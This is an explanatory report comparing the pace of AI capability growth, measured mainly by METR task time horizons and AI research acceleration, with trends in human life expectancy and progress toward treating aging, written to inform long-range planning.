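# AI capability growth and biomedical progress on aging: comparing their speeds and weighting them in long-range scenarios

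## What is being compared, and in what units

Artificial intelligence (AI) and the medicine of aging could each change human life within decades. AI researchers build computer systems that do work which used to need human thought, from translating a letter to proving a theorem. Researchers in geroscience, the study of the biology of aging, look for treatments that would keep bodies from declining with age. The *AI trajectory* is the course over time of what AI systems can do, however one measures it. The *aging trajectory* is the course over time of medicine's ability to slow, stop or reverse aging in humans. Anyone who plans decades ahead needs some view of their relative speeds, which is hard to form because the fields share no unit and because much of the hoped-for progress on aging would itself come from AI.

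### Aging and the length of a life

Aging is the loss of function and the growing risk of death that come with the years. It is distinct from any one disease: a child can have leukemia, and a 90-year-old man with no diagnosis can still walk slowly, heal badly and be far more likely to die this year than his grandson. *From promise to practice* (Marzetti, Calvani and Picca, 2025) notes that aging is the main risk factor for most chronic diseases, including cancer and heart disease, although the World Health Organization (WHO) does not class it as a disease. Treating aging is attractive because slowing it should lower a patient's risk of both cancer and stroke, whereas curing one cancer leaves the risk of stroke unchanged.

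Researchers disagree about how to define aging. *Disagreement on foundational principles of biological aging* (Gladyshev, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) reports 103 responses from people at a 2022 conference on aging, with no majority answer to any question. About 30% defined aging as loss of function over time, while others named accumulating damage or rising mortality. Asked when it begins, 22% chose the age of 20 and 18% chose gastrulation, an early stage of the embryo. Men's death rates do not rise between 20 and 25, but aging clocks, which are statistical models that estimate biological age from molecular or clinical measurements, show the same men getting older. A drug that lowered a 24-year-old man's clock reading would therefore be a success under one definition of aging and have no effect under another. There is wider agreement that the biology of aging can be the target of a treatment,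 a view shared by 87% of the experts consulted in *Selecting Appropriate Clinical Trial Endpoints for Geroscience Trials*.

Writers on aging use several measures of how long people live and stay healthy, and one can change without another. *Lifespan* is the time from a person's birth to their death. *Life expectancy* is an average over a population, and the figure in the news is usually *period life expectancy*, the average length of life if this year's death rates at each age stayed fixed. If death rates keep falling, babies born this year will on average live longer than this figure. Harvard Health Publishing's *Lifespan vs. healthspan* describes *healthspan* as the part of life reasonably free of disabling illness and pain. The equivalent for populations is *healthy life expectancy*, which WHO's *Healthy life expectancy at age 60* defines as the average number of years a person can expect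 to live in "full health" under current rates of death and illness. XPRIZE's *Healthy aging made possible*, a guide to a prize competition for treatments of age-related decline, puts the gap between life expectancy and healthy life expectancy at 12 years in the United States. A treatment that postponed disability from 70 to 78 in someone who still died at 82 would add eight years of healthspan without changing lifespan.

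*Longevity escape velocity* depends on another quantity, remaining life expectancy, which is the average number of years someone of a given age has left. A woman of 70 might have 16 years left, and a year later she would have a little more than 15 if medicine had not improved. Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medical progress adds at least one year to remaining life expectancy per calendar year, so that at 71 she still has 16 or more. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, called it "actuarial escape velocity" and put the required pace at a fall in death rates of about 10% a year. He stressed the word "remaining", which matters because fewer infant deaths raise life expectancy at birth but do not change how long a woman of 70 can expect to live. The comparison with rockets is loose, because a rocket at escape velocity can shut off its engine, whereas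 people stay at longevity escape velocity only as long as new treatments keep coming.

### AGI and superintelligence

One common measure of AI capability is the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Other measures include test scores and *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. People usually mark points on these scales by comparing AI with humans. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work, and *superintelligence* is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of it.

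Some authors set the bar for AGI elsewhere, sometimes much lower or higher. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They weight ten broad abilities from the psychology of intelligence testing equally and call a system AGI only if it scores 100%. GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, earned full marks in mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) require only the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. A system with one serious weakness could therefore be AGI by their definition but not by that of Hendrycks and colleagues. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) likewise notes that tests of the Hendrycks kind require parity across the whole profile, so an uneven system fails however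 strong its best abilities are. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues against using humans as the standard, because human cognition is not very general either, and favors measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks.

Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence as a system that would reliably outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. It would need perhaps a tenth of the time, so it would do roughly a decade of a whole research field's work in one year.

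### Forecasts, scenarios and weights

A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen. A careful forecast includes a *probability*, a number from 0 to 1 for how likely the forecaster thinks the event is. A *scenario* is a possible future that planners use to test their plans, whether or not anyone thinks it likely. A *weight* is the share of attention or resources that planners give to a scenario. It depends on the scenario's probability, the stakes, and how much preparation would help. A pension fund might give longevity escape velocity a 3% chance within its planning period and still devote a fifth of its stress testing to it, because the fund would run out of money in that scenario.

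### Three meanings of "faster"

Comparing AI and medicine by percentage growth is misleading, because hours of work and years of life can't be converted into each other and the percentages depend on choices that have nothing to do with progress. Suppose that over some period the time horizon of AI systems doubles from one hour to two while life expectancy rises from 80 years to 80.2. The growth rates are 100% and 0.25%, which would make AI 400 times as fast. But the 0.25% depends on counting years from birth. If a treatment gives a 75-year-old man with ten years left another fifth of a year, his expected age at death rises from 85 to 85.2, or less than 0.25%, while his remaining life expectancy rises from 10 years to 10.2, or 2%. The same treatment produces a growth rate more than eight times as high when we count years from today instead of from birth.

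The AI side has a version of this problem too. Genewein and colleagues consider the possibility that each further step in capability takes exponentially more effective compute. Compute would then grow exponentially while capability grew linearly, and an observer could call the same years explosive or steady depending on which one they measured. Both trajectories could be converted into money or human welfare, but the comparison would then depend entirely on how the conversion was done, and the result would be a judgment about value more than about speed. Growth rates remain useful within a trajectory, for asking whether AI or medicine is moving faster than it used to.

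A second approach is to choose an event on each trajectory and compare the expected dates, which share a unit. But the answer then depends on the choice of events, and the plausible candidates for aging are far apart.

The first milestone to consider is the approval of a drug for aging itself. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Affecting the Aging Trajectory* (2026), a summary of a meeting of regulators, researchers and drug companies, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no approval pathway for an aging indication, and that the field has no accepted measure for showing that a drug deserves one. Approval is a legal event that can come before or after a drug that slows aging exists. Regulators might approve a drug for aging that only modestly delays several diseases. A drug that really slowed aging might reach the market for diabetes or obesity and never be labeled for aging,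 since companies now develop such drugs for recognized diseases first. At the same meeting, David Allison of Baylor College of Medicine called the statement that aging is a disease a social judgment, which suggests that the timing of approval depends partly on when people settle that question.

"Ten added years of healthy life" can mean more than one thing. XPRIZE asks its competitors for a treatment that restores muscle, cognitive and immune function by at least ten years, in people aged 50 to 80, within twelve months. University of Utah's *A new chapter in healthy aging* describes the competing therapies as ones that could extend healthy human life by at least a decade. A woman of 70 with the grip, memory and immune response of a typical 60-year-old has regained ten years of function, but whether she gets ten extra healthy years depends on how long the effect lasts and on whether a problem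 the treatment did not address, such as a tumor, makes her ill as early as it would have anyway. A one-year trial can show the regained function, but showing the added decade requires a much longer follow-up or a quick measurement that reliably substitutes for one. If the threshold is ten more healthy years for the average citizen, and not just for those who take the treatment, price and access also matter.

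Longevity escape velocity is harder still, because it is a rate. A single treatment that added ten healthy years would not achieve it if no further treatments followed. De Grey argues that people who receive a first generation of therapies will live long enough to receive a second, better one. This works only if the second generation arrives before the benefits of the first wear off, and each later generation also arrives in time.

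The choice of milestones can change which field appears to be ahead, and by how much. Suppose, using invented dates, that AGI arrives in year 15, the first approval of a treatment for aging in year 10, ten added healthy years in year 30, and longevity escape velocity in year 60. Medicine is then five years ahead of AI if measured by the first approval, 15 years behind if measured by healthy years, and 45 years behind if measured by escape velocity. If the AI milestone is instead superintelligence, arriving in year 35, medicine is five years ahead when measured by healthy years.

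Dates have a further weakness when the event may never happen. Forecasters usually give the year by which they think the event is 50% likely to have happened. Someone who thinks longevity escape velocity has a 40% chance of ever arriving has no such year to give, and a group average can hide that some forecasters have none.

The third approach is to ask about the *delay*, the number of years between a threshold on the AI trajectory and a threshold on the aging trajectory. Although the delay is only the difference between the two dates, it is often the most useful thing to ask about because the trajectories are not independent. If AI does much of the research that leads to treatments, then AGI arriving ten years later will push back the treatments too, and a planner who treats the two dates as independent will spend effort on combinations that hardly ever occur. Asking about the delay also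 lets two people who disagree by twenty years about when AGI will come agree about what would have to happen in laboratories and clinics afterward. They can record that agreement as a *conditional forecast*, a forecast of one event on the assumption that another has happened.

Part of the delay would be research time that better AI could shorten. Genewein and colleagues describe forecasting here as weighing how much AI adds to research against how much more effort each further advance takes as a field matures. Another part is *non-compressible time*, which neither intelligence nor automation can shorten, such as the wait to see whether a treated body stays healthy. The length of the delay also depends on which AI threshold starts the count. Hendrycks and colleagues use AGI to mean an AI with the abilities of a well-educated adult, but such an AI is not necessarily a research biologist, so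 the count might sensibly start later. The delay may never end, since Genewein and colleagues say that even superintelligence would not be certain to "cure" ageing.

The delay has limits as a measure. It can be negative, as with the approval in the invented example. It is also unlikely to be constant, because more of the medical work would probably be done already if AGI arrived in fifty years than if it arrived in five. It also leaves out the starting date, which some people need.

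### Who needs the answer

Different planners need different thresholds. A pension fund pays its members for as long as they live, so it has to track lifespan. A treatment that extended health but not lifespan would change its payments much less. A health ministry cares more about healthspan, because years of illness and dependence fill its hospitals, and it will have to decide whether to pay for an approved drug long before anyone can measure the full benefit. Bodies that make AI policy hear the argument that slower AI development would cause deaths by delaying cures, and to weigh it they need to know how much of the progress on aging depends on AI.

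For individuals, the date matters as well as the delay, because a 75-year-old cannot wait through a long delay. Someone who just catches a series of treatments could live far longer than someone who just misses it. De Grey estimated that if death rates fell by 10% a year indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

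## Measured trends in AI capability

Forecasts of AI progress usually extrapolate the time horizon, using data mainly from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The measure appeals to people because its unit is the working time of a skilled person. Most people have an idea of what such a person can finish in a day, but few outside the field know what a model's score of 74% on some test means.

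### Timing the humans and testing the models

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience to do each task as fast as they can, and defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. Each AI model attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the model's success rate against task length.

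The curve falls from near-certain success on tasks of a few seconds to near-certain failure on very long ones. METR (2026), in a note on its modeling assumptions, gives a formula that one can write as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon works out at h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and less if the curve is shallower. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure, found 80% horizons roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. A model that manages half of all ten-hour tasks would on that ratio need tasks of about two hours before it succeeded four times in five.

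A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 27 hours, not to how long the model works. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The model also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of a new hire's work. Repeating a task doesn't make it longer, so a thousand one-hour math problems still count as one-hour tasks.

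### From one hour to 27

The time horizon of the best models was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The paper estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days (about 6.5 months) since 2019 and 130.8 days (about 4.3 months) since 2023. The estimate has become shorter as analysts give more weight to recent models.

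These figures don't quite match. An increase from one hour to 27 over 20 months is about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, which is slower than the fitted trend of one every 3.6 months. The first and last figures come from different sets of tasks, so they needn't agree exactly with the trend, but four months is a reasonable cautious estimate of the recent doubling time.

Other measures also show AI progress accelerating, though not in every area. The research group Epoch AI found acceleration on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, but none on a machine-learning test that gave models no external tools. A likely reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can grade the attempts. Models did worse on the work in METR's update that a computer can't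 grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues do find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so models are getting better at such work even though they lag there, and nobody yet knows whether the gap is closing.

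### Why the newest figures are the least certain

To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and it was running out of them. METR (2026) reported in February that the tasks driving its original calculation had mostly taken people eight hours or less, and it later warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Calibrating new tasks takes a lot of skilled work. Timing three people on each of forty 40-hour tasks takes 4,800 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person.

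Because there are so few long tasks, minor choices have a large effect on the estimates. METR reports in its note on modeling that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of tasks in AI research. The shape of the curve can also distort the estimates. Models occasionally fail trivial tasks, and the formula can only accommodate those failures by flattening the whole curve, which pushes the 50% point toward longer tasks. When METR's analyst changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record was now strictly better.

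Human completion times are also noisy. METR's analyst estimated that 80% of individual attempts take between about a third and three times a task's true length. Because of this noise, the longest time estimates are likely to be too high, which would inflate the horizons of the best models.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) propagated the uncertainty in human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

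A steady doubling time still wouldn't show that AI is improving in equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated how difficulty for AI varies with the time humans need, using 228 tasks, and found almost no change between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for heat, so claims that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" have no firm basis. This seems right about capability in the abstract, but a planner can avoid the problem by asking when AI will be able to do a particular kind of work, for which human working time is at least a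 usable scale.

### Extrapolating to a working year

Suppose the work is a project that would take one skilled person a working year, or 2,000 hours. Going from 27 hours to 2,000 is a 74-fold increase, or about 6.2 doublings. Starting in November 2026, these would take about 22 months at 3.6 months each, ending in September 2028. At seven months each, roughly the pace from 2019 to 2025, they would take about 43 months, ending in the middle of 2030.

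The 22-month figure applies if the drivers of the recent pace, including gains from reinforcement learning on checkable work, last through six more doublings. The 43-month figure applies if the recent pace was a temporary burst and the older trend resumes now. Neither figure covers a pace that keeps quickening because AI does more of the research, or one that drops below the historical trend because money or computing power runs short.

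The extrapolation is not very sensitive to errors in the starting level. If the true level today were 2.3 times lower than 27 hours, it would need another 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the fast pace and eight at the slow one. Requiring 80% reliability adds a longer delay. If the 80% horizon stays at a fifth of the 50% horizon, reaching a horizon of one working year at 80% success takes about 31 months at the fast pace and 60 at the slow one.

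Both calculations also assume that a 2,000-hour task exists in METR's sense, meaning a single piece of work that people can't usefully split up and whose result a program can check. But in most year-long projects, people divide the work among colleagues, change the goal halfway, and disagree afterward about whether the project succeeded.

The sharpest challenge to such extrapolations is Naam's (2026) *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares them with data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside the two companies. Naam estimates METR-style horizons for the same models from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*). At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google.

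Some of that gap may arise because employees' real requests can be vague or impossible, and a person would fail at those too. If the gap were a constant factor of 33, it would only delay the extrapolation by about five doublings, or 18 months at the fast pace. More seriously, Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. This record covers only four months at one company, but if the slower growth persists, the doubling time from METR's tasks is wrong for ordinary research work.

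### Computing power and cost

Whether this fast pace can last depends partly on how quickly its inputs grow. Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Capacity to run AI agents grew faster, by 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, which attributes the increase largely to newer chips and expects the rate to slow. Time horizons grew faster than either, so hardware alone doesn't explain the trend. Much of the rest presumably came from better algorithms and from shifting computing power toward the most productive kinds of training. That shift can only go so far, so if hardware growth keeps slowing, algorithms will have to improve faster to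 keep time horizons doubling every 3.6 months.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score drops about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. Epoch AI's example fell faster than this average. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test dropped 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

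The falling price applies to tasks AI can already do and doesn't predict when AI will first do something new. It still affects the delay between AI progress and medical progress, because soon after one very expensive system can do a research task, thousands of cheap copies can do it. Research is then limited by whatever the copies can't supply themselves.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

In AI research, one such limit is the computing power needed for experiments, so a system that chooses its experiments well gets more out of the same chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill separately from programming. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each of the eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training data, allowed 40 hours on a single high-end chip. Twenty-four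 human experts worked under the same conditions, and the model was compared with the best human attempt on each task.

Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' score in less than half the computing time (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for the experts' runs. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. Measured only by the quality of the final result, however, progress has not accelerated and has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Recent models have become much faster at matching experts' results, but have pulled ahead of those results more slowly.

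Jaffe and Sherburn also used an AI grader to look for new ideas in 540 of the models' official submissions and about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The grader found no structural component that was absent from the literature. It found none in the human submissions either, so the result may reflect the incentives of a 40-hour budget more than a lack of originality in the models. When they withheld the scoring function on four of the tasks, the efficiency of two models roughly halved, but with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

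*TasteVal* gives every participant a ready-made problem, so it doesn't test the ability to choose which problem is worth working on. Results were less impressive on one test of that ability, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), in which models judged which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with labels from experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers.

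The most direct evidence on whether AI assistance speeds up a whole company comes from Anthropic, where a METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and the team tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated increase in pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

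In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a single big jump, at the model called Mythos, followed by progress at the earlier rate. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the public models alone fit that pattern. The difference matters for extrapolation because a single jump brings every later date forward by the same few months, while a faster rate brings distant dates forward by much more than near ones.

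Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI must be helping individual researchers if an AI company's overall progress is twice as fast. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If each had supplied half of it, and computing power keeps growing as before, algorithmic progress must triple for the total to double. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labor and experiments, which need chips. If the two matter equally, tripling the output with the same chips takes nine times the labor. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates a range of four to nine times, then raises it to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

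The equal shares are assumptions, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain, but the general argument also applies to medicine. Where experiments limit progress, making the researchers' own work ten times faster may only double the pace of results, and experiments on aging take far longer than experiments on chips.

By contrast, Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress as of October, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the laboratory's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. The laboratory attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organizational investment. In a later interview, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in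 which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

Both statements could be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, progress slows unless the effort behind it keeps growing, and AI might have supplied much of that growth while the index stayed on its earlier trend. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer work in mind. The October finding deserves more weight because it came with measurements, whereas "major factor" is vague. Together with METR's estimate for Anthropic, the evidence makes some acceleration likely in at least one leading company, but how large it is and how far it extends to the rest of the industry remain uncertain.

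### Outside software

METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, at different absolute levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model could therefore have a 27-hour horizon in software and a horizon of minutes in another occupation. Even within software, models perform worse on work with unclear goals and no automatic check, as Kwa and colleagues found when they compared messier tasks with cleaner ones.

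Some work in aging research resembles METR's tasks. Writing a program to analyze blood samples from a trial, for example, is a software job with a fairly checkable result, so METR's trend is a reasonable guide to when AI can do it unaided. Much of the rest is laboratory work with cells, chemicals and live animals. None of the measurements here test whether an AI system can keep a cell culture alive for a month or notice that a mouse is ill for reasons unrelated to the drug.

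They also do not measure non-compressible time. Scoring a submission in *TasteVal* typically takes less than ten minutes, so a model can learn from dozens of failures within one run, whereas a study of whether a drug extends mouse lifespan takes years. A model with a horizon of 2,000 hours might design a better trial of an aging drug than today's scientists do, but its horizon cannot be used to estimate when the trial would end.

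## Measured trends in human mortality

Nobody measures medicine's ability to slow aging as directly as METR measures what AI systems can do. The closest long-term record is death counts by age, which some countries have kept for well over a century. Death rates are an indirect guide to the aging trajectory because they also reflect infections, accidents, smoking and wealth. But they show how quickly lives have lengthened under past medicine, and researchers can use them to calculate how much faster progress would have to be to reach longevity escape velocity.

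### The record since 1840

In *In Search of Limits*, Wilmoth estimated from fragmentary evidence that people lived about 25 years on average for most of history. By 1900, the average was around 50 in the most fortunate countries. *Broken limits to life expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) tracks the highest national life expectancy for women in each year since 1840. This record rose from a little more than 45 years in Sweden in 1840 to almost 85 in Japan by the time of the article. A straight line fits the rise nearly perfectly (r² = 0.992), with a slope of 0.243 years, or almost three months, per calendar year. The men's record rose by 0.222 years per year.

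Life expectancy kept rising at the same pace, although the causes changed. Before 1950 most of the gain came from fewer deaths among the young, and afterward mainly from longer survival past 65. A 65-year-old Japanese woman could expect to live another 13 years in 1950 and another 22 by about 2000, and her chance of living to 100 rose from less than one in 1,000 to one in 20.

*Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?* disputes the straight-line trend. It argues that the pace of gains has varied with their cause, and was slower during the "cardiovascular revolution", when deaths from heart disease and stroke fell, than during the earlier fight against infectious diseases. Forecasters who accept the straight line can extend it, since a new source of gains has always taken over when an old one ran out. But if each source has its own pace, the future trend depends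 on the pace of the next one, which nobody knows.

### How past forecasts fared

Experts have repeatedly announced a ceiling on life expectancy. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin estimated the lowest death rate that each age group could reach and calculated a maximum life expectancy of 64.75 years. American life expectancy was then about 57. Dublin had no data for New Zealand, where women outside the Maori population had already reached 65.93 in 1921. Oeppen and Vaupel collected such ceilings from 1928 to 1990 and found that life expectancy had exceeded them, on average, five years after publication. Our World in Data's *The rise of maximum life expectancy* (2020) includes an updated version of their chart, which shows each ceiling as a horizontal line that record life expectancy soon crosses.

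S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues proposed the last of these ceilings in 1990, when they wrote that people aged 50 should not expect more than 35 further years unless someone learned to control the rate of aging. Japanese women's life expectancy at age 50 passed 35 years in 1996.

Oeppen and Vaupel's own forecast has not done well either. They suggested that record life expectancy might keep rising by 2.5 years a decade and reach 100 in about six decades. At that pace, the record would have risen from almost 85 to about 91 by 2025. Japanese women's life expectancy that year was 87.33, according to News On Japan's *Japan Life Expectancy Rises for Both Men and Women*. To reach 100 by the early 2060s, the record would now have to rise by about a third of a year annually, faster than the forecast pace.

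Official forecasters in Japan made the opposite mistake and underestimated the gains. In 1997 they projected that life expectancy for men and women together would be 82.95 years in 2050. The 2025 figures for the two sexes average about 84.3, so Japan passed that level at least 25 years early. Over the last quarter century, both the people who expected gains nearly to stop and those who extended the earlier trend were wrong.

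### The evidence of slowing

*Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the 21st Century*, by Olshansky and colleagues (*Nature Aging*, 2024), uses death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Japan, South Korea, Australia, France, Italy, Switzerland, Sweden, Spain, Hong Kong and the United States. According to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, gains in life expectancy slowed in almost all of these places. South Korea and Hong Kong were the exceptions, perhaps because much of their improvement came late. ABC News' *Don't expect human life expectancy to grow much more, researcher says* reports that the average gain fell from about two and a half years per decade in 1990 to one and a half in the 2010s, with almost no gain in the United States.

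If nobody died before 50, life expectancy would rise by a year and a half at most, according to the study. Early deaths are now so rare in these countries that nearly all further gains have to come from older people. In Hong Kong, which had the longest-lived population in the study, 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 are expected to reach 100.

Olshansky regards the data as "a definitive yes" to the 1990 prediction, which included a ceiling of about 85 years on life expectancy at birth. Japanese women exceed that ceiling by more than two years, but Japan as a whole and South Korea are still slightly below it. The prediction that gains would slow has held up much better than the cap on remaining life expectancy at age 50, which was exceeded after six years. Even so, life expectancy in the longest-lived populations rose by an average of six and a half years after 1990, according to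 UIC's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*. Over 29 years, that is about 0.22 years per year, close to the old pace, so the evidence for a slowdown comes mostly from the later part of the period.

Period life expectancy can also mislead, because it mixes people born in very different times. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) instead follows cohorts, each made up of everyone born in a given year, in 23 rich countries. For cohorts born from 1900 to 1938, the highest national life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each new birth year. If that had continued, people born in 1980 in the leading country would live to 100 on average. Most people born since 1939 are still alive, so the paper uses six forecasting methods to complete their life histories. Under all six, the forecast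 gain for cohorts born between 1939 and 2000 is only 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, and none of these cohorts reaches an average of 100.

To check whether the methods are too pessimistic, Andrade and colleagues tested five of them on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans are largely known. One method underestimated the leading country's life expectancy by 2.37 years on average, or 79% of the shortfall it forecasts for the next 20 cohorts. Another was off by 0.36 years, or 13% of its forecast shortfall. Errors in the methods may therefore explain some of the predicted slowdown, but probably not all of it.

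More than half of the slowdown in cohort life expectancy gains comes from mortality under age five. Saving a newborn adds perhaps 80 years to one life, compared with fewer than ten for saving an 80-year-old. The cohorts born early in the 20th century benefited from a huge fall in child deaths that can't be repeated. In the worked example of Switzerland, the yearly gain drops from 0.52 years to 0.20, and ages up to 20 account for 70% of the drop. The contribution from people over 60 falls only from 0.11 years to 0.09. Gains in cohort life expectancy can therefore slow sharply while medicine for older people improves about as fast as before. However, the figure for people over 60 is mostly a forecast, so it doesn't prove that this is happening.

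Andrade and colleagues then doubled the forecast rate of improvement at every age. The Swiss gain rose to 0.32 years per cohort, still well short of the historical pace. They conclude that even large new gains are unlikely to reverse the slowdown for people alive today. However, they tested only a doubling, and escape velocity would require a much larger increase.

### The newest figures, and the case for renewed gains

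Life expectancy was rising again in several leading countries in 2025. In Japan it rose by 0.20 years for women and 0.25 for men, the first increase in two years. La Télé's *Longévité au Japon* (2026) lists Sweden first for men, at 82.52 years, with Switzerland at 82.4. South Korea reached 84.0 for both sexes combined, according to The Korea Times' *Babies born in 2025 expected to live to age 84* (2026). Stobbe's *Life is actually getting better—and longer—for Americans* (2026) reports that the United States recorded its highest figure ever, 79 years, in 2024. The country probably exceeded that figure in 2025.

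One good year is weak evidence about the trend, especially so soon after a pandemic. The gain may also have nothing to do with aging. *U.S. Life Expectancy Reaches New Record High in 2025* (Hayden, 2026) names the continued fall in overdose deaths as a key reason for the American improvement. Preventing overdose deaths at age 30 raises life expectancy considerably without slowing aging.

The best evidence that life expectancy can keep rising comes from comparing regions within countries. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) covers 450 regions of Western Europe, home to about 400 million people, from 1992 to 2019. Averaged over all regions, the yearly gain in life expectancy fell from 101 days in the 1990s to 65 in the 2010s for men, and from 72 to 40 for women. The fall was steepest in the regions with the lowest life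 expectancy, where men's yearly gain dropped from 129 days to 59. The slowdown was much milder in the leading tenth of regions, where the yearly gain fell from 90 days to 77 for men and from 60 to 44 for women.

Bonnet and colleagues found that mortality improvements slowed first in the lagging regions, which fell further behind the leaders. One would expect the opposite if people were running into a biological ceiling. They trace the overall slowdown mainly to ages 55 to 74, and point to smoking, alcohol, poor diet and economic trouble, which other regions have partly avoided.

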